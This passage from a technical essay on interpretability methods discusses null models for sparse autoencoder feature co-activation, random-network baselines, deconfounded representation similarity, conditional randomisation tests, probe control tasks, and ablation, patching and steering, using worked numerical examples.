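In the line-break example, however, this remedy fails. After subtraction, both features are zero everywhere except on line breaks. All 100 line breaks in a document contribute to the real covariance, but after a document shuffle, only about 10 positions have a line break in both documents. The shuffled covariances therefore vary too little, by a factor of about 3.2, so chance variation would often look significant. This violates the condition for such tests in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* that the residuals behave the same way after a shift as before.

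Studying one type of token at a time would be safer. For example, a researcher could keep only the line breaks in each document, in their original order, and shuffle these shorter series between documents on the same topic.

### When the groups define a feature away

Some features are themselves topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) argues that each SAE feature acts as a small topic, and that its activation measures how much of that topic a document contains. In that case, a null model that shuffles within topics could control for the feature itself as well as the confounder.

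Suppose the "Python code" feature is active on 98 per cent of Python tokens and the indentation feature on 20 per cent. Even if the indentation feature is never active without "Python code", shuffling within Python text can reduce their joint activations by only 2 per cent. If "Python code" is active on every Python token, shuffling within Python text leaves the number of joint activations unchanged, so the test cannot detect even a strong link.

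A high p value in this case is not evidence against a link. The "Python code" feature is itself the topic, so there may be no useful answer to whether it and indentation are linked beyond their shared topic. An intervention could still show whether one feature affects the other.

Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many tokens belong to groups in which both features vary. They can also add an artificial link to the data and check that the test detects it. For instance, they can switch on one feature in a small share of the places where the other is active.

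Repeating the analysis with increasingly fine groups also helps. If the excess keeps shrinking while both features still vary within the groups, confounding is the likely explanation. If it levels off, a link is more plausible, although a cause that none of the labels capture would produce the same result.

### Random weights and random dictionaries

The null models for training and for the dictionary come in several versions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) varied the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network unchanged and held parts of the SAE fixed. An SAE's encoder determines which inputs activate each feature, and its decoder contains the feature directions.

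| Version | What it keeps | What it makes random |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | All the weights, including the initial vector for each token |
| Weights random except token vectors | The trained token vectors and output weights | All the other weights |
| Weights from before training | The network's actual starting point | All the weights, possibly on a different scale from the trained ones |
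| Noise as input | All the trained weights except the token vectors | The token vectors, with a new one each time a token appears |
| Frozen decoder | A trained encoder | The feature directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | A trained encoder and small changes to the directions | The starting directions, which must stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 |
| Frozen encoder | Trained directions and activation thresholds | The encoder directions, which largely determine what activates each feature |

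The right null model depends on which part of training the claim is about. If a pattern of links is stronger in the trained network than in one with random weights but trained token vectors, the token vectors alone cannot explain it. For claims about co-activation, the most relevant SAE is one with a frozen encoder, because the encoder fixes each feature's response in advance. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn which features to activate together.

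Random networks and partly frozen SAEs can score surprisingly close to normal ones on standard quality measures, so a high score doesn't remove the need for comparison with a null model.

These null models cannot test a particular pair of features, because an SAE trained on a random network learns a different dictionary, which may have no "Python code" feature. Researchers can compare only overall quantities, such as the distribution of log odds ratios across all pairs. Each random version gives one value, so a p value of 0.05 needs at least 19 versions. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training 19 would take about nine and a half days.

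Training can also strengthen links by teaching the network to recognise topics. To separate this effect from other effects of training, a researcher could shuffle activations within topics in both the trained and the random network, then compare how much co-activation remains.

### The nearest existing tests

No published paper seems to have applied a topic-preserving null model to pairs of SAE features, though someone may have tried it in a forum post. The nearest work is *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained SAEs whose features can remain active across tokens. For each feature, they counted how often every other feature was active within 16 tokens of it and divided each count by the count expected by chance. They called the eight features with the highest ratios its partners.

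In the examples Luo and colleagues show, a feature and its partners shared a topic, such as sports, clinical studies or family. They then followed each passage of exam questions with a new document on the same subject or a different one. A feature's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, for up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features with similar firing rates and persistence showed no such difference.

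Topic therefore explains at least part of the strongest co-activation in these SAEs. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much co-activation would remain with topic held fixed, because they calculated their chance level from the whole corpus.

They also found that a feature's past activity helped to reconstruct later activation vectors, and tested whether adding its partners' activity helped further. The partners helped only slightly more than random features whose directions overlapped with the original feature's to the same degree. Features with the most similar directions helped more. This is weak evidence that much of the co-activation reflects the text, although reconstruction tests for a link only indirectly.

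*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a null model close to the missing one, but for single features. It measures how often a feature is active in both of two neighbouring passages, then compares this with the rate for passages of matching length from different documents. To adapt this for pairs, a researcher could count how often two features are active in the same passage and compare that with the rate across passages from different documents on the same topic.

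### Testing 134 million pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching that threshold by shuffling alone would take 2.7 billion shuffles.

Token shuffles do not need to be run, because exact formulas give the probability of each result, even when the shuffling is done within groups. Document shuffles have no such simple formula, so researchers need another way to estimate very small p values.

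Geirnaert and colleagues fit a normal distribution to Fisher-transformed correlations from a limited number of shuffles. This works well for their recordings but would fail for rare features. Suppose two independent features are each active on 100 of a million tokens. The expected number of joint activations is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single joint activation is 9.9 standard deviations above the mean. That would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but it happens by chance in 1 per cent of such pairs. If every feature were this rare, 1.3 million pairs would have at least one joint activation.

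Another approach uses the largest value across all comparisons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) do this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* when they look for the most similar layers in two networks. They shuffle the samples 200 times, record the highest similarity between any two layers after each shuffle, and compare the maximum from the unshuffled data with these values.

For features, the threshold would be the value that the largest association exceeds in only 5 per cent of shuffles. Any pair whose association in the unshuffled data is above it is significant after correction for all 134 million pairs. If the pairs connect two layers, the researcher can shuffle the documents in the same way for every feature in the later layer, which keeps the correlations within each layer. The measure of association has to be comparable across firing rates. Otherwise rare pairs like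 the one above would set the threshold and hide links between common features.

The simplest solution may be to test fewer pairs. A researcher could use half the documents to choose the 1,000 most promising pairs and the other half to test them. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 0.00005, which requires only about 20,000 shuffles to reach.

### A procedure

A test of a link between learned features could go as follows.

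1. State the claim. Specify whether the features should be active on the same token, in the same passage or in the same document, and whether the claim is about the text, the network or the SAE.

2. List the shared causes. For most pairs these will include topic, language, position and type of token. Long activation vectors and SAE faults such as mixing can also make features correlate, and no shuffle of the text will reveal them.

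3. Choose the null model that keeps those causes, and repeat the whole analysis on every randomised data set. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying neural activity, reruns all of its processing after each shuffle. If a researcher selects common features, draws edges and then looks for clusters, the shuffled data should go through the same steps.

4. Choose an effect size before looking at the results. The log odds ratio within groups is a good choice because it does not depend on firing rates. Gröger and colleagues instead rescale the observed score s:

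   calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

Here τ is the value that 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, and s_max is the highest possible score. For φ in the code example, the calibrated score is 0.11 after shuffling across the whole corpus and zero after shuffling within code and prose separately.

5. Correct for every pair examined, including those discarded along the way.

6. Repeat the test on new documents. Luo and colleagues found each feature's partners in 2,048 documents and tested them in 512 others. Effect sizes will usually shrink, because the pairs with the highest scores in the first sample were partly lucky. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) counts documents, not tokens, as the samples in its confidence intervals, and treats variation between SAE training runs separately. A link should also hold up in an SAE trained from a different starting point,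 if that SAE has matching features.

7. Intervene on the pairs that remain. For features in different layers, this means changing the earlier one and measuring the later one. For features in the same layer, a researcher can only test whether they affect the same later feature or output. The control should be random features with similar firing rates and activation sizes. Deng and colleagues removed clusters of highly correlated features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For most prompts, only two or three of the clusters had a large effect.

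## What happens to published findings when they are compared with a null?

Researchers have repeated several standard analyses on random networks, random dictionaries and shuffled data. Some published findings disappeared when compared with these nulls, and others became much smaller. Most of these comparisons concern single features or whole networks, not links between features, but what they show depends on the null model just as it would for links.

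### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

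The researchers repeated the experiment with BERT, an early language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the principal components of each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level.

With 300 sentences, any correlation above 0.11 or below −0.11 is significant at the 0.05 level. If a researcher tested 50 components in each of 12 layers, chance alone would produce about 30 such correlations. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.22. The paper deliberately omits this correction and states that these correlations would not be significant with it.

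The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from a layer's activations, and its result is harder to dismiss. The probe did better than guessing on sentences outside its training data, although the network had learned nothing.

### Random networks pass on real information

The probe works because a random network still gives different activations to different words. Suppose each word has a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and a sentence of 20 different words is represented by the sum of their vectors. The inner product of this sum with the vector for "awful" is about 1 if the sentence contains "awful" and about 0 if it doesn't. The other words add noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. A cut-off at 0.5 is about three standard deviations from both values, so it is nearly always right.

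A probe can learn this cut-off from labelled reviews. The correlation between the activations and sentiment is then real and would hold in new reviews. It is spurious only in the sense that it doesn't show that the network has learned to compute sentiment.

The same is true of links. If one feature in a random network responds to "import" and another responds to "def", both will be active in Python files. Their correlation correctly describes the text, but the network did not have to learn anything about Python.

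To find out how much training adds, researchers can compare a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper does this for three kinds of probe, with 20 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | What is random | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | All the weights | Every layer is better, by a wide margin | No layer is significantly better |
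| Parts of speech, from BERT | All the weights | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places, from Pythia-160M | All the weights except the token vectors | Even the token vectors alone are much better | The final layers are better by about 25 standard deviations |

BERT may still learn something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over random networks grew in later layers, and the test was too weak to detect a modest improvement reliably. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5 per cent level only if it beats all 20. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would need at least 239 random networks, so the results for parts of speech could not have survived it, however large the effect was.

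For places, the improvement over random networks is 25 standard deviations, but the paper describes it as slight. The standard deviation is small because random networks give similar results to one another. This null model also keeps the token vectors, which already contain some of the geographical information, so the comparison measures only what the later layers add.

The paper suggests other null models, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained version. It describes removing false findings like the salmon's as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network could all pass a comparison with a random network.

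### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe them.

They tested the descriptions with a task called fuzzing. A language model sees a description and some text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

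The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored worse in small models such as Pythia-70M. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that these scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

When each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. This suggests a latent can score high just because each token always has the same vector, which is also true in a random network.

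Networks with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights were more similar to the trained network than Pythia's actual initial weights were. Someone who used only the initial weights as a null might therefore attribute to training a difference that comes from the scale of the weights.

Heap and colleagues did find a clear difference in what the latents responded to. They measured it with entropy:

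H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token type t, across the passages where it is most active. The entropy is 0 bits for a latent that is active only on "the" and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight token types.

In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. Most latents in the random networks seem to detect one or a few words.

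A co-activation graph based on sentences would form sensible groups even if every latent responded to a single word. Latents for "lungs" and "oxygen", for example, would never be active on the same token, but they would often be active in the same sentence because the words belong to the same topic. A graph from an SAE trained on a random network could therefore pass the check that Winnicki and colleagues used, which was whether the graph recovers the chapters of a textbook.

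A comparison of graphs from trained and random networks should therefore include entropy, because two graphs could have equally clear groups even if one links words and the other links abstract concepts.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time.

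When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones.

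The features in these simulations were independent, so any correlation between latents, apart from sampling error, would have come from the SAE. If an SAE for a language model also recovers few of the true features, most nodes in its correlation network do not represent single features, and a better test for the edges will not change what the nodes represent.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs:

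| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test changes latents to alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for which language Parisians speak stays French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

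Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, partly because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder was best at detecting concepts and the soft-frozen decoder was best at causal editing. No single baseline in the table matched the trained SAE on both.

The scores also need a baseline. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it never alters the intended fact but always leaves the others alone. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. In layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from an edit that changes nothing.

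Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the non-significant comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than you might expect from its name. Training can give a direction of length 1 a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to its random starting point while keeping the required cosine similarity of 0.8 with that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of matching a given true feature closely, but a component of 0.6 could still carry a lot of information about it.

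Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the free component to 0.31, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the concept detection score only to 0.64. This is better evidence that the measures do not require correct feature directions.

The SAE with a frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for claims about co-activation. Its advantage over chance at detecting concepts was about three fifths of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. Two latents that match the same concept by luck will also tend to be active together, so even the frozen-encoder SAE should produce some links that look meaningful.

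### Similar networks or similar inputs?

Shared inputs can also make whole networks look alike. A common measure of similarity between networks is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, a researcher makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the tables for two networks, after centring:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / ( ‖K‖ ‖L‖ )

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

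In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared two pairs of ResNets, a kind of image network, on 20 small photographs. One pair was a trained ResNet and a copy that had been trained further on similar photographs. They made the other pair effectively random by taking two copies of the trained network and adding a large amount of noise to every weight, with different noise for each copy.

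In the first layer, the CKA was 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the trained pair. Photographs with similar pixels produced similar activations in both random networks, so the two tables were nearly the same.

To correct for this, Cui and colleagues made a third table, K⁰, of how similar the photographs themselves were. They regressed each network's table on it and kept the residuals:

K′ = K − αK⁰

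where α is the regression coefficient. They then calculated CKA from the residuals, after a small adjustment to make them valid inputs for the formula. The similarity fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which reversed the order.

This is essentially partial correlation, with pairs of photographs as the samples and their similarity as the variable held fixed. The three-variable formula roughly explains why the order changed. If the tables of both networks in a pair correlate equally with the input table, the results imply that this correlation is about 0.99 for each random network and 0.91 for each trained one. Almost everything the random networks had in common therefore came from the photographs.

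The remaining 0.43 may have several causes. The regression is linear, so it may miss some of the input's influence. There were also only 20 photographs, and CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs and many units.

Cui and colleagues tested the correction more thoroughly with 50 pairs of trained networks. They counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random ones, which they made either by adding noise to the trained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer:

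| Part of the network | CKA, noise / shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise / shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| Block 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| Block 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In block 3, the result for ordinary CKA depended entirely on how the random networks were made. The correction removed this dependence in the early blocks but did little to reduce it in later ones.

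Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really differ, because the networks had learned to recognise different kinds of object. Alternatively, similarity between pixels may be a poor description of what later layers have in common. When they regressed on the previous layer instead of the input, they found more of the trained pairs in later blocks, but this method discards everything the earlier layers have computed.

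Benefits elsewhere were uneven. For a language model given further training in one of four languages, the correlation between representation similarity and the similarity of the languages' texts rose from −0.36 to 0.92, although four languages is a very small sample. The correlation for predicting whether image networks would have similar accuracy on distorted photographs rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

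### Do larger models converge?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' representations become more similar as the models improve, even when one model processes images and the other text. Gröger and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images and their matching texts from Wikipedia. For each of 204 pairs of vision and language models, they took the highest similarity between any two layers, as earlier researchers had done.

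Larger models can score higher on such a test for two reasons unrelated to convergence.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. If X and Y hold independent random numbers with variance 1, the average sum of their squared covariances is:

d_X · d_Y / (n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the two widths and n is the number of inputs. Each covariance is small, but wide layers have a great many of them. If both widths equal d, this makes the expected CKA roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers of width 256 would score about 0.20, and unrelated layers of width 4,096 would score about 0.80.

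The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to search. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768. If the scores for unrelated layers were independent and Gaussian, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the difference would be smaller.

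Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effects of layer width and model depth by shuffling which text goes with which image. Every layer keeps its width and activations, so a wide layer still gets a high score after the shuffle. They also repeated the search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle, so a deeper model has the same advantage in the shuffled data.

They then measured how strongly the raw and the calibrated scores rose with the ability of the language model:

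| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall arrangement of the inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | How well one arrangement fits the other after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which 10 inputs are closest to each input | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in overall arrangement therefore came mostly from model size. The correlation of 0.45 is above zero, but the 204 pairs come from far fewer models, so they provide less evidence than 204 independent pairs would.

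Correcting for chance hardly changed the agreement about neighbours, because its expected value for unrelated models is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever their width. The models matched on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with models that process video.

### What the shuffle does not correct

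Shuffling the texts also separates each text from the image it describes, so the calibrated score includes everything that the two models have in common because they received related inputs.

Suppose the 1,024 inputs form 32 topics of 32 inputs each. Both models place inputs from the same topic close together, but within a topic their arrangements are random and unrelated. Each input's 10 nearest neighbours in each model will be random members of its topic, so the two sets will share 10/31, or 32 per cent, of their members on average. After a full shuffle they will share only about 1 per cent. The models will therefore pass the test easily, even though they share only the grouping by topic.

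A researcher could instead shuffle texts only within their topic. The shuffled data would then also have an expected agreement of 32 per cent, and the calibrated score would be close to zero. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles like this when samples come in groups.

The full shuffle is still suitable if convergence only means that different models learn to recognise the same topics.

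All 204 pairs received the same inputs, so the inputs alone cannot easily explain why agreement rose with ability. Better models may agree more just because they separate topics better. A comparison within topics would show whether they also agree more about finer distinctions.

Cui and colleagues correct for the influence of shared inputs by regressing out input similarity, while Gröger and colleagues correct for the bias from wide layers by shuffling. Neither method corrects for both. Two random networks that process the same large set of images could therefore pass the shuffle test with a high score.

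### Claims about features that pass

Some claims about features have survived comparison with a null model. *The Geometry of Concepts* found that features active in the same blocks of text have more similar directions than they would if the directions were random or the labels were shuffled. Li and colleagues found that groups of attention heads matched known roles better in a trained network than in one with random weights.

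The result about directions is a sound description, but it does not show that the network learned to place related features close together. If activations varied equally in all directions, the scores an SAE gives two features would have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between their encoder directions. Features with similar directions would then be active together even in a random network.

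To test whether training is responsible, a researcher would need to measure the same relation in SAEs trained on random networks.

Claims about individual neurons need a different null model. Suppose a researcher matches each neuron in one language model to the most strongly correlated of 3,072 neurons in another. Some matches will have high correlations because there are so many candidates, and because both models are run on the same text.

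The researcher can rotate the second model's activations at random, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them, and then repeat the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among its suggested null models. A rotation keeps the text, the number of candidates and all the information in the layer, but removes whatever is special about single neurons. It leaves linear CKA unchanged, so it cannot serve as a null model for that measure.

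If the second model were an exact copy of the first, every neuron would have a match with a correlation of 1. After rotation, the best correlations would be below 0.1, assuming the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A large drop like this is good evidence that both models represent some of the same things with single neurons.

The matched neurons might still be correlated only because they respond to the same word. Two neurons that are each active only on "the" would match perfectly before rotation and poorly after it, so they would pass the test. Calculating the correlation separately for each token type would show whether two neurons are correlated beyond their response to the current word.

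## Does a feature that fires alongside a behaviour cause it?

Researchers often want to know whether a feature affects what a model writes, and a shared cause can mislead them here just as it does with pairs of features. Suppose 20 per cent of the prompts sent to a chatbot are medical. A feature is active on 90 per cent of those and on 5 per cent of the rest. The model adds a disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, to 70 per cent of its medical answers and 5 per cent of its other answers, whatever the feature does. In 10,000 prompts:

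| Prompts | Number | Answers with a disclaimer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, feature on | 1,800 | 1,260 | 70% |
| Medical, feature off | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Other, feature on | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Other, feature off | 7,600 | 380 | 5% |

Within each topic, answers are equally likely to have a disclaimer whether the feature is on or off. Across all topics combined, however, 58 per cent of answers have a disclaimer when the feature is on and 7 per cent when it is off. The correlation is 0.56, so a researcher who looked only at the combined data could easily call this a disclaimer feature.

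### When a comparison within topics can decide

Now suppose that the feature is how the model represents "medical", and that disclaimers depend only on the feature, so topic affects them only through it. If the model adds a disclaimer to 77.6 per cent of answers when the feature is on and 1.2 per cent when it is off, the rates for the two topics are still 70 and 5 per cent.

| Prompts | Disclaimer rate if the feature has no effect | Disclaimer rate if it carries the whole effect |
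|---|---|---|
| Medical, feature on | 70% | 78% |
| Medical, feature off | 70% | 1% |
| Other, feature on | 5% | 78% |
| Other, feature off | 5% | 1% |

The informative prompts are the medical ones where the feature stays off and any non-medical ones where it comes on. Among the 200 medical prompts with the feature off, we would expect 140 disclaimers if the feature has no effect, and about two if it accounts for the whole effect of medical content on disclaimers.

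If the feature were on for 99.9 per cent of medical prompts, only two of the 2,000 would be left to compare. If it were on for every medical prompt and no others, none would be left. Both explanations would then predict the same rates, and the researcher could not distinguish them by observing more prompts.

Exceptions can be misleading, because some may occur only when a prompt has the wrong topic label. If half of the 200 "medical" prompts with the feature off are not really medical, only 37.5 per cent of the 200 will get a disclaimer, compared with 70 per cent when the feature is on. The feature would then seem to affect whether the model adds a disclaimer, even if it has no effect.

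Absorption can cause the opposite mistake, leading a researcher to conclude that a feature has no effect when it does. The general medical feature may be off because a more specific one, for prescription drugs, has fired in its place. If both features lead to disclaimers, the rate of disclaimers will be the same whether the general one is on or off.

### The conditional randomisation test

The statistics paper *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the conditional randomisation test, which combines conditioning with a null model. The researcher estimates how a feature depends on other variables, then uses that estimate to draw a new value of the feature for every prompt, without looking at the output. After many redraws, the researcher calculates a p value by comparing the real association with the redrawn ones.

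If topic is the only other variable in the disclaimer example, each redraw turns the feature on with probability 0.9 for medical prompts and 0.05 for the rest. The redrawn feature is then on for an average of 1,280 answers with disclaimers (1,400 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.05), which equals the real count. Shuffling the feature across all prompts would give an average of 396, and the real count would be 56 standard deviations above that average. If topic affected disclaimers only through the feature, the real count would be about 1,708, or 36 standard deviations above the average for redraws within topics.

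With a single variable like topic, redrawing is almost the same as shuffling within groups. Redrawing is more useful when no two prompts match, because the researcher can estimate the feature's probability from many variables, such as prompt length and the activity of other features.

The test can give a false positive if that estimate is wrong. If the researcher thought the feature was on for 85 per cent of medical prompts instead of 90, the expected number would fall to 1,210, and the real number would be five standard deviations higher even though the feature has no effect. Conditioning on too many features can leave the test unable to detect a real effect. An SAE calculates all its features from the same activation vector, so the others may almost determine the one being tested, and the redrawn values would then be nearly the same as the real ones.

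*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a related method from *Panning for Gold* to SAE features. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the outcome. A feature passes if it is sufficiently more useful than its knockoff for predicting the outcome. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M passed as predictors of whether a film review was positive.

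Enkhbayar calls these genuine computational features, but the outcome variable was the sentiment label that people had given each review, not the model's output. The result therefore shows only that the features carry information about sentiment. Enkhbayar also generated the knockoffs as if the features were Gaussian, which SAE features are not, so the true false discovery rate could be higher. The other 383 features are not necessarily noise, because a test can miss real associations.

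### Running the model again

The conditional randomisation test keeps the output fixed, so even a perfect version detects only association. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, redraw part of a model's input and run the model again. They point out that the usual null hypothesis of conditional independence would always be false here, because a neural network calculates its output from all of its inputs and changing any of them changes the output at least slightly. So they instead test whether the original output is surprisingly large compared with the outputs after redrawing.

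For film reviews, they used one copy of BERT to predict sentiment and another to suggest replacement words. They tested 95,518 words in 1,000 reviews, and about 4 per cent passed, including "terrible" and "wonderful". For photographs, they used a model that fills in missing areas.

In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship reduced the model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.97 to 0.05. Replacing an empty patch of sky reduced it to 0.81, and the method marked that patch as important too. Burns and colleagues attribute the second result to an unrealistic replacement. Researchers could test an internal feature the same way, by redrawing its activation and running the rest of the model, but unrealistic values would be a problem there too.

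### Control tasks for probes

A researcher might also train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model will add a disclaimer. A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing, as the untrained networks showed. A control task measures how much of the probe's success could come from memorising words.

For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label. "Dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy of the part-of-speech probe. The difference is called selectivity.

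If a large probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, while a simple one scores 95 and 70, the simple probe's result is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, because that probe is much worse at memorising arbitrary labels. To run the same test for disclaimers, a researcher could give each disease or drug a random label and see how well a probe learns those labels.

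Control tasks do not test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which probes found information that came from a network's word vectors but that the network did not use. One way to test for use is to intervene on the model by removing the information and checking whether its behaviour changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

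In an intervention, the researcher controls when the feature is active, so its activity no longer has to depend on the topic. This works even for a feature that is normally active on every medical prompt and no others.

Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting its activation to zero, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Ablation reduces the disclaimer rate for medical answers from 70 per cent to about 1 per cent if the feature carries the whole effect of topic, and leaves it at 70 per cent if the feature has no effect.

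Researchers sometimes set the feature to its average or to its value on a random prompt instead. If the feature has an activation of 10 on 22 per cent of prompts and zero on the rest, its average is 2.2, a value that never occurs naturally. Using values from random prompts avoids this problem, but would leave the feature on 22 per cent of the time and the disclaimer rate for medical answers at 18 per cent. How important a feature seems can therefore depend on the method.

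Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one prompt could ask for the right dose of ibuprofen for a child, and the other for the right dose of fertiliser for a rose. If copying the feature's activation from the ibuprofen run into the fertiliser run produces a disclaimer, the feature can carry at least part of the prompt's effect on whether the model gives one.

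Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation vector h:

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. It tests whether more of the feature produces more of the behaviour. A feature can pass this test but fail ablation if the model has other ways to produce the behaviour. It can also fail steering but pass ablation if the behaviour requires several features at once.

### Unnatural activations

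Steering often pushes activations further than they would go naturally. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model states that it is an AI. The standard method would label it an AI disclaimer feature.

Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature at a strength of 1,000 reduced this to zero. At 500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. Amplifying a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B produced a cleaner switch, to a voice that used "we".

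The label described when the feature was active but did not predict the effect of amplifying it. However, the average length of the activation vector was about 1,577, so a push of 500 or 1,000 is very large and may not show what the feature does at its usual strength.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual checks for this kind of damage, which look for repeated loops and unusual length, missed it in some answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. So if a steered model stops adding disclaimers, it may just have stopped writing proper answers.

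*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether steering puts a model into the state it naturally enters when doing a task. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new rule, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that steering promoted particular output words instead of recreating the model's understanding of the task.

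Patching can also put the network in a state that does not occur naturally. Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions. The activation along a is 2 in medical prompts and 0 elsewhere, but later layers do not use it. The activation along b is always 0, but raising it to 1 would cause later layers to add a disclaimer.

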